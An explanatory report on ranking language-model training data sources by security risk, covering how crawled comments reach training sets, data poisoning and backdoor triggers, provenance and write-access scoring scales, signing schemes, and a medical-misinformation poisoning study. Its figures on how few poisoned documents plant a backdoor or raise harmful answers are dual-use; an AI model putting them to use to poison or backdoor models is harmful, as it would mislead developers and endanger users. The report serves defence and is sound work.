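# Ranking training data sources by security risk

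## Why data sources are ranked by risk

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from its training data. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, train on data from many sources, including copied web pages, encyclopaedias, program code, licensed collections and sample answers that people are paid to write. A data source is a body of training data with one origin and one set of people able to change it. Anyone who can change a source can influence every model that later trains on it. Developers cannot examine all their sources with equal care, so they can rank them by security risk to decide which to examine first.

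### From collection to fine-tuning

Training begins with collecting text, most of which comes from crawlers, programs that follow links and copy the pages they reach. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training collection, come from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. Software then reduces each page to plain text, filters out pages that are too short, too repetitive, in the wrong language or badly written, and removes duplicates. The remaining text is used for pretraining, the long first stage of training on broad data. Fine-tuning, a smaller stage that uses example conversations and people's judgements of which answers are better, then shapes how the model treats its users.

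Someone with no position at the developer or its suppliers can reach this process through the open web. Graf and colleagues measured how far text in public comments on web pages gets. They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid posting anything to a live site, they replaced the comments with test text in stored copies of the pages. About 72% of the test text survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of what was left passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13% of documents. That share is small but larger than Wikipedia's, which is 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

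The estimate covers one crawl and one open set of filters, and it may well be too high because it leaves out moderators, who would delete some comments before a crawler arrived. The same researchers also analyzed automated advertisements, which let strangers put content on other people's pages too. They found no route into the training data, because the content of the advertisements does not appear in the text that crawlers keep. Assessing a source's risk therefore requires following its text through the pipeline, since strangers may be able to add content to a page without reaching the training set.

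Fine-tuning data is harder for outsiders to reach. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that attacks on the later stages of training assume access that ordinary web users lack. Suppliers, however, have that access. Developers typically get their example conversations from crowd workers or open-source contributors and find them hard to vet, according to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). Some teams depend on suppliers even more. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022) describes teams that download a pretrained model from a source they cannot vouch for, and others that provide their own data but let another company control the whole training process.

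Insiders are also a risk. *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, tells developers to guard data against insider threats and network intruders from the moment they take it in. An employee with write access to the stored text can add, change or delete it, and may be able to do so after every filter has run.

### Poisoning and backdoors

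Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. Cinà and colleagues, who reviewed more than 100 papers on the subject, sort the attacks by aim. Some degrade the model's overall performance, while those they call targeted cause errors only on a few chosen inputs.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes a harmless demonstration in which researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic trained language models to produce gibberish whenever the input contained "sudo", a command that computer administrators use. An attacker wants the model to behave normally the rest of the time, so standard evaluations can miss a backdoor if testers never enter the trigger,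 as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) explains. A few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, even in a large model.

It is much less clear how often this happens outside the laboratory. The usual example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned offensive statements from the people who talked to it. In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries state that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data, but they name no case. ExecutiveGov also reports on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tried to get AI models to repeat its propaganda. Popular chatbots have cited the network's pages, but those citations may come from live web searches, so they do not establish that the propaganda got into anyone's training data. The case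 for taking poisoning seriously rests mainly on experiments and measured exposure, because few incidents have been documented.

### Why effort has to be rationed

Graf and colleagues describe pretraining datasets as "beyond what humans can scrutinize", and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that poisoning is hard to detect in large and complex datasets, especially when the tampering happened at the source. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on hidden behaviours in AI models, reports that the training process assumes sources are legitimate and stable. The process therefore offers no protection against a malicious change, which can blend into the rest of the data.

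Ordinary cleaning does not solve the problem either, because the filters select for quality and a poisoned page can be well written. When Graf and colleagues replaced the original comments on pages with planted text, 5.5% of the pages passed the filters, compared with 7.2% when the comments were left in place. The difference was not significant.

Checks designed for security take more computation. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues described an early one in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017). They grouped training data by origin, such as the sensor or account that sent it, trained the model with and without each group, and removed any group whose absence made the model more accurate. The method beat an earlier defence in simulations, but it requires retraining the model for every group. This is practical for the small classifiers in their experiments, but for a large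 language model it would mean repeating the most compute-intensive step of the project once per source.

Discarding doubtful data can also make a model less accurate. Murphy, Roedig and colleagues (2023), in *Towards trust-based data weighting in machine learning*, trained a model to predict Californian house values and treated between 10% and 90% of its training records as suspect. Discarding the suspect records did little harm when they were few. As their share grew, the predictions got worse, and keeping the records at a low weight worked better than dropping them. The set-up somewhat favours that result, since only about half of the suspect records had been altered. Suspicion in practice is at least as imprecise, because a team that drops a whole source when part of it looks risky also loses the good data in it.

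Organisations settle some of these questions by budget before any analysis starts. The Australian Cyber Security Centre acknowledges that one defence, training several models on different datasets and comparing them, may be impractical for lower-risk uses. The NSA and its partners advise organisations that cannot afford proper checks not to use web-crawled data until some infrastructure for trust exists. Few developers of general language models could follow that advice, because so much of their training text comes from crawls.

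Some evidence suggests that the origin of data is a better guide to its risk than its content. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports a test on the stored memory of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks and keeps notes for later. Stored memory is not training data, but the problem is much the same. The experimenters added 360 false memories, 1.2% of the total, and the agent's accuracy on 120 questions fell from 85% to 30%. A filter that checked the content of each new memory rejected none of the 360. When memories were ranked by the trustworthiness of their origin, the memory kept 56% of its usefulness under attack, up from 35%.

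The reason, according to *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), is that an attacker who writes the text controls every signal a checker draws from it, but usually cannot control the record of where it came from. But both tests assumed the trust labels were correct. In the first, the experimenters had marked every false memory as untrusted. In the second, an "oracle" assigned the trust levels and nobody verified them. Real teams have to work out the labels themselves, which is most of the difficulty.

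### Risk as likelihood times loss

Security analysts usually define risk as the likelihood of a harmful event multiplied by the loss it would cause. For a data source this product is the expected loss:

expected loss = (chance of a successful attack through the source) × (loss that the attack would cause)

In a hypothetical example, a team estimates that an attack through its web crawl has a 5% chance of succeeding over the life of a model and would cost $200,000 to fix. It estimates that an attack through a fine-tuning contractor has a 1% chance of succeeding and would cost $3 million to fix. The expected losses are $10,000 for the crawl and $30,000 for the contractor, so the contractor ranks first even though an attack there is five times less likely to succeed. A team that considered only likelihood would have focused on the crawl.

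No one has reliable figures for the first factor, because known attacks are too few to count. A team can, however, look at the conditions that make an attack easier or harder to carry out and to hide. Four attributes of a source describe them:

- Provenance is the record of where the data came from and what happened to it on the way.
- Write access covers who can add, change or delete data in the source, and how easily.
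- The rate of change matters because an inspection tells a team little about text that arrives after it.
- The integrity record is what people know of past tampering, errors and corrections, and how hard anyone looked.

Each attribute gets a score from 1 (safest) to 5 (riskiest), and the four together form the source's exposure score. Exposure stands in for likelihood but is not a probability, so a score of 4 does not mean an attack is twice as likely as a score of 2. The loss needs a separate estimate, called influence, of how much a successful attack through the source could change the model and how much harm that would do.

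### What official guidance asks for

The fullest official advice on training data is the information sheet of May 2025. NSA wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies ask organisations to track provenance in a signed ledger that people can add to but not delete from. They also ask organisations to verify files with hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if the file changes, and ask whoever revises a dataset to sign the revision digitally. Continuing risk assessments should then "prioritize actions". The agencies prefer agreement among many sites to a developer's own list of trusted domains for web-crawled data.

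These measures protect data mainly after someone has published or collected it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that a hash confirms that a file matches what the publisher released, but does not detect earlier changes. In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Sherman (2025) finds that established security practice covers many of the risks to AI data, but that access controls and encryption would not adequately deal with poisoned training data. He recommends filtering the data and adopting a "Know Your Supplier" rule, under which developers check the security practices of everyone who provides it.

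The eight-country guidance, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre last updated in March 2026, covers the whole AI supply chain. It includes quarantine and testing for outside data, a preference for reputable providers, and an inventory of components. The agencies leave each organisation to decide the order of these measures from its own risk assessment.

Neither document supplies a scale for scoring data sources, and neither do the frameworks they cite. The 2025 sheet refers readers to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) complain in *CORTEX* that this framework has no formal method for quantifying risk. The eight-country guidance maps its risks to NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning, but according to Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) in *FRAME*, NIST leaves the system's owner to set priorities there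 too. An organisation that follows these references must therefore still rely on its own judgement. The agencies have reasons for this, since a hospital and a chatbot company stand to lose quite different things, but they could still have provided a common scale for exposure alone.

### The missing test

A search of work published up to December 2026 found no scheme that scores training data sources on these four attributes and tests the scores against real or simulated attacks, and the closest schemes score something else.

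*FRAME* ranks the attacks that a given machine-learning system faces. The owner answers a questionnaire, and the software combines the answers with success rates from published experiments to estimate the likelihood of each attack. It multiplies that likelihood by the attack's impact and reports a score from 0 to 10. Shapira and colleagues tried it on six systems and found that its rankings agreed well with those of specialists. This test only compares the rankings with expert opinion, and the specialists may share a mistake. A more basic obstacle to ranking data sources this way is that FRAME uses a single factor for the attacker's ability to manipulate training data across the whole system, so a public crawl and a contractor's private file would share one answer.

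*CORTEX* also multiplies likelihood by impact, then adjusts the result for factors such as regulation and where the system operates. Muhammad and colleagues built it from more than 1,200 recorded incidents, which they sorted into 29 vulnerability groups. They simulated how the score might vary, but did not stage attacks to test whether high scores were accurate.

*Data Provenance*, a guide page from the US research organisation RAND, lists signals that could feed into a trust score, such as citation counts and institutional affiliation, but offers neither a scale nor a test. Murphy and colleagues used trust scores under simulated tampering, but they gave the low scores to exactly the data they had chosen to tamper with. Their experiment shows what correct scores are useful for, but leaves open whether anyone could assign them without already knowing which data had been tampered with.

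*Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) may come closest to finding risk rather than assuming it. Its AI agents audited datasets they had found on the web, scored each on five sub-tasks, and then gave an overall verdict. All five scores strongly predicted a high-risk verdict. But the agents had based the verdict on those same scores, so the correlation is better evidence that they reasoned consistently than that they flagged the poisoned datasets.

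## Listing the sources and deciding what counts as one

A ranking starts with a list of every body of data used to train the model. The team first has to decide how large each entry should be. Millions of site owners can add content to a web crawl, and a single score for the whole crawl would hide the differences between them. Scoring every page is unworkable because a crawl of a billion pages would take about 32 years at one second per page.

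One option is to count each package of data as a single source. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the template for that summary and defines a dataset as "a single, pre-packaged collection of data", so a whole snapshot of Common Crawl counts as one. This definition suits the template's main purpose, which is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, but it is less suited to security because one package can mix a government's web pages with posts by anonymous strangers.

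### A rule for splitting

For security, the team should split an entry if different groups of people can change different parts of the data, or if those parts take different routes into training. A group is everyone with the same kind of access. Two bloggers who each registered a website belong to one group, since neither needed anyone's permission. The web editors of a government agency belong to another, because an attacker would have to get a job there or break into its systems to gain the same access. The route matters because everyone who handles the data on the way can change it too, and because one route may have filters that another lacks.

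The rule also combines entries. If the same workers write two files and upload them through the same account, the files count as one source, no matter how different their contents are, because anyone who could tamper with one file could tamper with the other.

In a crawl, the rule separates pages that anyone can create or post on from pages that only a known organisation's staff can change. It can split a single page, since a newspaper's journalists control an article and its readers control the comments below it. Pages taken from Common Crawl and pages the team crawls itself are also separate entries, because Common Crawl's operators could alter only the pages they supplied.

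A code host is a site where programmers store and share software. In an established project, a few maintainers approve each change to the code, but anyone with a free account can start a new project or post in an established project's discussion threads. Established projects therefore count as one source, and new projects and discussion threads count as another. A ready-made code collection needs its own entry even if all its files came from the same host, because the people who assembled it could have changed them.

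At a labelling contractor, workers write examples, reviewers correct them and an office sends the finished file to the client. This is one source as long as the same people handle every batch. If the contractor gives part of the work to a subcontractor, that part becomes a separate source. Ratings that workers enter directly into the client's software are also a separate source, because they bypass the contractor's reviewers.

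A team can stop splitting a source when the new entries would get the same scores and the same checks. If it knows that a source is mixed but cannot separate the parts, it should score the whole source by its most exposed part. This wastes some inspection on safe data but avoids hiding the risky data in an average.

### Sources that inventories leave out

Sherman warns policymakers against concentrating on one kind of AI data at a time, and his list of seven components includes testing data and finished models as well as training data. An inventory that covers only the documents a team has collected would miss testing data, finished models, and the data that the team's own product generates.

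User feedback is easy to overlook because much of it contains no text. Users click to approve or reject an answer, and fine-tuning later uses the clicks to adjust the model. Anyone with an account can write to this source. Paid workers also provide preference ratings by comparing two answers and choosing the better one. These ratings can look identical to user feedback in storage, but they need a separate entry because they come from different people.

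Model-written data is common in fine-tuning. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 fine-tuning datasets. Models had generated about 45% of those restricted to non-commercial or academic use, and under 14% of the rest. The gap exists partly because the audit treated OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence. People who can change such data include those who run the generating model, those who write its prompts and, less directly, those who can alter its training data. Reading the output is a weak check because a model can pass on traits that are not visible in its text.

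Evaluation sets belong on the inventory, with a note of their purpose, even though they are not supposed to train the model. Teams use them to choose between versions of a model, so someone who could edit the test questions could make a faulty version look sound.

Inherited models are the largest omission. A team that fine-tunes another developer's model also inherits the effects of all the data used to train it. The EU template lets the team report only the data it added, along with the original model's name and a link to its summary, if one exists. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the case of Bielik, a model from the open collaboration SpeakLeash. Bielik's published summary describes it as a fine-tuned version of Mistral, but the paper's search in January 2026 found no summary from Mistral's developer.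 A team in that position can list the inherited model as one source, name its developer as the party able to change it, and record its training data as unknown.

### Collections inside collections

Many datasets are built from other datasets. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents identify the sources of 83 widely used fine-tuning datasets by reading their documentation, then repeat the search for each source. The search produced a network of 430 datasets with 971 links between them. Mathematics datasets had the most layers of ancestry, nearly three on average, and 19 datasets drew directly on one popular collection of mathematics problems.

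A dataset can inherit weaknesses from the datasets it draws on. Caco-1.3M, a mathematics dataset, contains about 38% of the questions in Omni-MATH, a test of olympiad-level problems. The questions entered indirectly, through two other datasets its creators used that already contained them. Li and colleagues found leaked test questions of this kind in 19 datasets. Nobody planted them as an attack, but poisoned examples could spread the same way, although some would not survive the rewriting that often happens between one dataset and the next.

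Nesting can also duplicate records. The dataset open-instruct-v1 included the same source more than once, which made 46% of its content redundant. A poisoned example in that source could have been duplicated too.

A derived dataset normally holds a copy of its original from a particular date. Later attacks on the original, and later corrections to it, cannot reach the copy until someone rebuilds it. An inventory should therefore list each entry's parents and the date of the copy. A derived dataset inherits its parents' weaknesses, and its compilers can also change it. Listing parents also shows when entries that look independent share a source. For example, about 15% of the datasets that Longpre and colleagues audited draw on Wikipedia.

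A dataset's parents can be hard to find. Longpre and colleagues had volunteers read about 500 academic papers to establish where the text in their datasets originally came from. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports a similar effort for datasets used in reinforcement learning, where a model practises on problems with checkable answers. It traced the datasets to five core sources. Later creators had reused parts of two of these without clear credit. The automated method of Li and colleagues also depends on documentation, so it misses any parent that a dataset's creators forgot to document or chose to hide.

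### What existing records contain

Several kinds of record can save a team some of this work, though most of their designers had copyright, privacy or software maintenance in mind. One is the datasheet, a document in which the creators of a dataset explain how and why they made it. Its standard headings cover composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. A careful creator might mention who updates the data under maintenance, but no heading is devoted to unauthorised changes. Longpre and colleagues noted in 2023 that creators were publishing fewer datasheets.

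Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models and datasets, has a shorter form. A model's page can list its licence, its training datasets and the model it came from (*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, 2026), but many creators leave the datasets out. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 152,246 models, nearly all liked by at least one user. They could link only 26% to an identifiable training dataset, even after counting datasets listed for a model's ancestors. Almost a fifth of the dataset names they collected matched nothing on the site.

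Even completed fields are unreliable. The Data Provenance Initiative, the project behind the audit by Longpre and colleagues, compared the dataset licences it found with those listed on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code. Depending on the site, 69% to 72% of the datasets had no licence listed. The auditors' own search reduced that share to about 30%. In 16% to 29% of cases, the site described the licence as more permissive than it was. Records of who can edit a dataset are probably no better, since a licence takes only one line to state and users have a legal reason to check it. The initiative's own records cover sources, creators, dates and licences, but have no field for write access or past tampering. Neither the 2023 audit nor its extension to other media, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), is a security review.

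Bills of materials are more closely related to security. A software bill of materials is an ingredient list for a program. SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats for writing one, now have AI extensions that can describe models and datasets. Jewitt and colleagues point out that these formats rely on people entering reliable licence information. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) adds that AI bills of materials describe single items without connecting them into a full map of dependencies, so a team that discovers a bad dataset cannot easily find everything derived from it. The paper recommends that suppliers exchange signed statements about what each item came from.

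In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what an AI bill of materials should contain. Its ten elements for datasets include a hash, the origin and collection method, and any other dataset from which most of the data came. The list includes a version and the date of the last update for models but not for datasets, so a revised dataset might show up only as a different hash. None of the ten elements covers who can alter the data or whether anyone has tampered with it. Access controls appear elsewhere in the list, as a security measure for the AI model or system.

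The EU template has fields for the names of large public datasets, the period of any crawl, user data and model-written data. Developers must also list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by amount of content, with a lower threshold for small companies. That list would mostly leave out the obscure sites that an attacker could set up or buy most cheaply. For data licensed from rights holders, developers only have to say whether they used any and whether it is text, images or something else. The template has no fields for hashes, write access or past incidents.

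Few developers had completed it by early 2026. Blankvoort and colleagues found four summaries, plus a Microsoft document with a similar layout, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California has a comparable law, in force since January 2026. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* says developers must disclose 12 kinds of information about their datasets, including the sources or owners, the collection period and whether collection is ongoing. Knowing whether collection is ongoing helps show how fast a source changes, but the list doesn't include who can edit the data. xAI has asked an appeals court to block enforcement against it. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular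 AI, 2026) reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November.

A team can therefore copy origins, dates and hashes from existing records it trusts, but it has to find out for itself who can change each source and what has gone wrong with it before.

### Six invented sources

An invented example shows what a finished inventory might look like. A team is training a model on text and images from six sources:

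| Source | Contents | Who outside the team can change it | Route into training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Open web crawl | Pages that the team's own crawler copies | Anyone who runs a website or can post on one | Text extraction and quality filters, then pretraining |
| B. Encyclopedia snapshot | One copy of an encyclopedia that the public can edit | Any editor before the copy, and the publisher that hosts it | Download from the publisher, then pretraining |
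| C. Image links from 2021 | A fixed list of web addresses with captions | Whoever now controls each address | Download of each image, then pretraining |
| D. Fine-tuning examples | Questions with sample answers | The contractor's workers, reviewers and managers | Files from the contractor, then fine-tuning |
| E. User ratings | Users' approval or rejection of the model's answers | Anyone with an account | Product logs, then fine-tuning |
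| F. Court opinions | A fixed archive under licence | The publisher, before delivery | A single delivery, then pretraining |

The table leaves out the team's own staff, who could alter all six sources after collection. The team starts from an untrained model, so it has no inherited model to list. It keeps its evaluation questions in a separate inventory.

Source A still mixes newspapers and government sites with other pages. The team can't reliably separate them, so it will score the whole crawl by its most open part. The crawler also collects pages from the encyclopedia in B. The team deletes those pages from A, but some of the encyclopedia's text will remain because other websites republish its articles.

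The images in Source C can change even though its list has stayed the same since 2021. The list contains only addresses and captions. The images are on other people's servers, and the team receives whatever those servers send on the day of the download.

D and E are both used for fine-tuning, but the team lists them separately because a contractor's employees write D and the public writes E. The contract for D forbids workers to copy answers from a chatbot. The team cannot tell whether they comply, so its entry for D notes that some examples may be model-written.

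## Scoring origin and write access

Once the team has finished the inventory, it can start scoring sources, beginning with provenance and write access. A source can score well on one and badly on the other. A website that verifies and publishes every contributor's name has good provenance, but it scores badly on write access if it posts whatever they send.

### A scale for provenance

| Score | Test |
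|---|---|
| 5 | For at least some records, the team cannot name any person, organisation or account that wrote or selected them. |
| 4 | Every record has a named origin, but the only evidence is the word of whoever supplied it. |
| 3 | Documents trace each record to its origin, but the team cannot confirm that it received the same data that they describe. |
| 2 | Documents trace each record to its origin, and the team has checked its copy against the publisher's hash or signature. Nobody signed the earlier steps. |
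| 1 | Everyone who wrote, changed or passed on the data signed their step, and the team checked every signature before training. |

A source gets the safest score whose test it meets in full.

Many commercial datasets will score 4. NSA and its partners advise buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a supplier's systems are free from known compromised data. A certificate gives the buyer someone to hold responsible, but it covers only compromises the supplier knows about, so a supplier could honestly sign one without ever checking for them.

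A bill of materials can support a score of 3 but not much higher. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that such a list lets a user find every product containing a faulty component, but does not record who introduced a change or whether a person reviewed it. The in-toto system fills that gap for software with signed records of each production step, which a user can compare with the expected steps.

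Software engineers also have a graded scale, called SLSA. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes it as running from a basic record of how someone built a program, at Level 1, to isolated builds with two-person review, at Level 4. SLSA does not cover how the program gets from the builder to the user. Sigstore, a service for signing software, has a similar gap, because its public log shows who signed a file but not which site distributed it. This matters for datasets too, because a stranger could publish a lookalike dataset under a familiar name with a valid signature, and a team that checked only for a valid signature would accept it. A score of 1 therefore requires the team to know in advance whose signatures to expect.

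Inside an organisation, a score of 1 would involve, in part, the signed revisions that NSA and its partners ask for. The agencies also want each altered item added to the database as a new entry, with a note of what changed. Before every training run, the team verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, the team stops the run and audits the database.

Few outside sources can yet show every change made to a dataset since its creation. The eight-country guidance on AI supply chains, which New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) also publishes as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, describes methods for doing this as still in development.

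### What hashes and signatures show

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) explains that a hash is useful for security because it is very hard to find two files with the same hash or to construct a file that produces a given hash. If an intruder changes one word in an archive of court opinions, the archive's hash will no longer match the one the publisher computed.

Checking a file against the publisher's hash works only if the hash is genuine. An intruder who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash. To guard against this, the publisher can digitally sign the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the secret key, the intruder cannot produce a valid signature for the altered file.

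Neither method shows that the data was sound when the publisher released it. If a worker at a labelling contractor writes a poisoned example before the contractor signs the file, the hash covers that example too, and every later check will pass as long as the file hasn't changed. If a team later finds the bad example, the signature lets them trace it to the contractor, and to the worker as well if workers sign their own submissions.

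Web pages are even harder to verify because they have no approved original. NSA and its partners note that a page's owner may legitimately change any amount of it, so a changed hash doesn't indicate an attack. A team can hash its crawl after collecting it to detect later changes to the stored copy, but the hash doesn't show whether the pages were tampered with before collection.

Checking large datasets also takes time, so teams may be tempted to check once and never again. Gan and Ghodsi recommend checking regularly, and ideally before every use, because an insider can alter data that has already passed. They reduce the cost with hash trees. The software hashes each block of data separately, then hashes the results in pairs until one code remains. In a tree of 1,048,576 records, a change to one record means recomputing 21 hashes instead of more than a million. They also use a type of hash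 that adds up across sources:

hash(A and B together) = hash(A) + hash(B), if A and B share no records

A team that knows the hash of each source can check the hash of the combined training set. *Sentry* ran these calculations on graphics processors, the chips that train most models, and checked datasets up to 180 times faster than a conventional processor did. The speed helps with repeated checks, but the system relies on the data provider being honest and having kept its keys safe.

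### Stokes and colleagues' design and its successors

Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, proposed an early system for tracking training data with signatures. The three Microsoft researchers observed that people copied datasets widely but that publishers rarely offered more than a hash on a website. They were also dissatisfied with software that looks for poison statistically, because it misses some bad data and flags some good data. Their system, VAMP, extends an earlier one for authenticating photographs, video and audio. It works in four steps:

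1. The creator of a dataset computes its hashes and puts them in a manifest, a signed file that describes the dataset.
2. The creator uploads the manifest to an online service, which can also record it in a public ledger. The ledger fixes the order in which manifests appeared. A signature alone depends on the signer's clock, which an attacker could set.
3. Before training, the developer checks the signatures and recomputes the hashes of the data, the labels and the training software.
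4. After training, the developer signs a manifest for the model, with pointers back to the manifests of everything used to make it.

When datasets are nested, the pointers let investigators trace a poisoned dataset forward to every model and derived dataset that declared it as a parent.

The paper's title overstates what the design can do. VAMP catches changes made after the creator has signed, and Stokes and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that this is only one class of poisoning. They also assume that the online service, the ledger, the certificate authorities and every computer's operating system are secure. They built the system as a web service, but the paper describes no trial against an attacker.

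*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) relaxes some of those assumptions by treating data producers, hosting sites and the cloud companies that run the training as possible attackers. Every transformation of the data or model must produce an authenticated record, so that a verifier can detect skipped or reordered steps. Parts of the process run inside a protected area of the processor, which can provide evidence of what software is running there. The researchers tested *Atlas* on fine-tuning two existing models, a much smaller task than pretraining a large one. *Atlas* still depends on a trusted service to issue the records.

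Adoption has begun with finished models. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) lists an open specification for signing models and reports that NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its own catalogue. It also lists a proposed internet standard, dated August 2026, for records that run from training data to a model's output, but this is one individual's draft and the standards body has not backed it. For now, a team that wants signed training data will usually have to ask for it in the contract.

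### A scale for write access

A team can best judge write access by imagining an attacker who wants to add, change or delete one record. It asks who could do it, what it would cost, whether anyone would check that person's identity, and who would review the record before training.

| Score | Test |
|---|---|
| 5 | A stranger can write for little or nothing, with no identity check, and no person reviews the record before the team collects it. |
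| 4 | A stranger can write, but has to buy control of the record or get past people who review changes. |
| 3 | Only people whom an organisation has identified and admitted can write. Reviewers check some of their work. |
| 2 | Only a small, identified group can write, and a second person approves every record. An administrator could still bypass the approval. |
| 1 | Software refuses any change that two identified people have not approved. Nobody can bypass it alone. |

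Confirming an email address does not count as an identity check, since anyone can open another email account. Automatic quality filters also do not count as review, since well-written poisoned text can pass them.

You can't infer much about who can change a data source from who can read it. Anyone can read a published court opinion, but very few people can change one. Hardly anyone outside a company can read its logs of user ratings, but anyone with an account can add to them. Security teams often concentrate on preventing leaks, so a team should not treat a supplier's assurance that its data is "secure" as an answer about write access. Sherman gives the example of a company that fails to restrict access to its stored training data, so employees download it to their own devices. That would be a serious leak, but it would not change the training data. He also describes an organisation in which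 a security team protects a dataset that only the research team may modify. The researchers count towards the write-access score, and so do the security staff if they could give themselves permission to edit.

Insiders don't need to break in. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern who sabotaged AI models at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. A team should therefore count everyone whose position would let them write to a source, including temporary staff, subcontractors and the administrators who grant permissions. Teams can easily forget outside firms. Sherman imagines a startup that protects its own accounts with strong passwords and two-factor authentication, but an attacker could still get in through its many vendors and contractors.

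An outsider with stolen credentials has the same access as an insider, so the same scale can cover both. The team can ask what a thief could do with one person's login. At a score of 3, the thief could submit records in that person's name, but the attack would work only if reviewers missed them. At a score of 1, the thief would also need a second person's login. A larger group adds risk because there are more logins to steal.

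The scores below exclude risk from the team's own staff. If the team stores all its data under the same controls, this risk is the same for every source and does not affect the ranking.

### Controls that start too late

Sherman argues that whether a control helps against poisoning depends on when it takes effect. When an organisation copies text from the web, integrity checks will reveal changes made after collection, and encryption and access controls on its servers will make such changes harder. But if an attacker poisoned the page before the crawler arrived, these measures will protect the poisoned text. For that kind of poison, he refers developers to US government guidance on removing suspect samples before training.

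The argument holds for controls on a developer's own systems, but not for controls at the source. An encyclopedia that locks a page, or a contractor that requires two people to approve each example, can stop poisoned data before anyone collects it. The write-access score should therefore measure the source's controls, regardless of how good the developer's own are.

Filtering is also the least settled part of the advice. NSA and its partners call it an active area of research and a "best-effort endeavor", and say they cannot yet prescribe precise methods for web-scale data. A team using a source that anyone can write to may need a filter but find no good one. This is a reason not to lower a write-access score just because a filter exists.

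### A test case with 22 sources

The closest published precedent for a write-access score is in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). Alber, Yang and colleagues rated the 22 parts of The Pile, a popular open training collection, and classed 15 as "stable" and 7 as "vulnerable".

The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* defines a part as vulnerable if its contents do not go through well-structured human moderation, such as peer review, expert verification or government vetting, and gives a reason for each rating. The researchers judged each part as if someone were collecting it again today, so having a fixed copy did not make a part stable. The vulnerable parts are Common Crawl, GitHub, Hacker News, Stack Exchange, user-submitted film subtitles, YouTube subtitles, and OpenWebText, a collection of web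 pages that Reddit users had recommended. The stable parts include medical papers and abstracts from the US National Library of Medicine, European Parliament documents, patents and court opinions.

Most of the medical material in The Pile is in the stable parts, mainly the two from the National Library of Medicine. Amplyfi, a market intelligence company, reports the paper's finding that 27.4% of the medical concepts come from vulnerable parts. A developer who dropped those parts would lose that share of the medical coverage.

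To test how medical misinformation affects a model, the researchers then had a chatbot write 50,000 false medical articles for less than $100. Because false text is so cheap to produce, the write-access scale measures only what it takes to get text into a source. The researchers trained six models of 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on data containing 0.5% or 1% false articles, and one clean model for comparison. They trained larger models, of 4 billion parameters, with much less misinformation. People then reviewed hundreds of passages the models wrote from ordinary openings, such as the name of a treatment followed by "risks".

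The smallest dose of poisoned data that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001% of the training tokens (words and word fragments). The larger models trained on 104.7 billion tokens, so this was about a million tokens, or roughly 1,700 average-length articles. A 2025 review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, puts the increase in harmful answers at 4.8%. Alber and colleagues found that standard benchmarks, including medical examination questions, did not reveal this modest effect, because the poisoned models did as well on them as clean ones.

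Repairs after training did not work well either. The researchers instructed a poisoned model to follow the best medical evidence, gave it relevant abstracts, and fine-tuned another on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced the harm, although the models had no training in following instructions, so a commercial chatbot might respond better. Checking the models' answers against a database of 416,302 known medical relationships did help. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, though about one in five of the passages it flagged was harmless. This method checks a model's answers, not its training data, and few other subjects have such a database.

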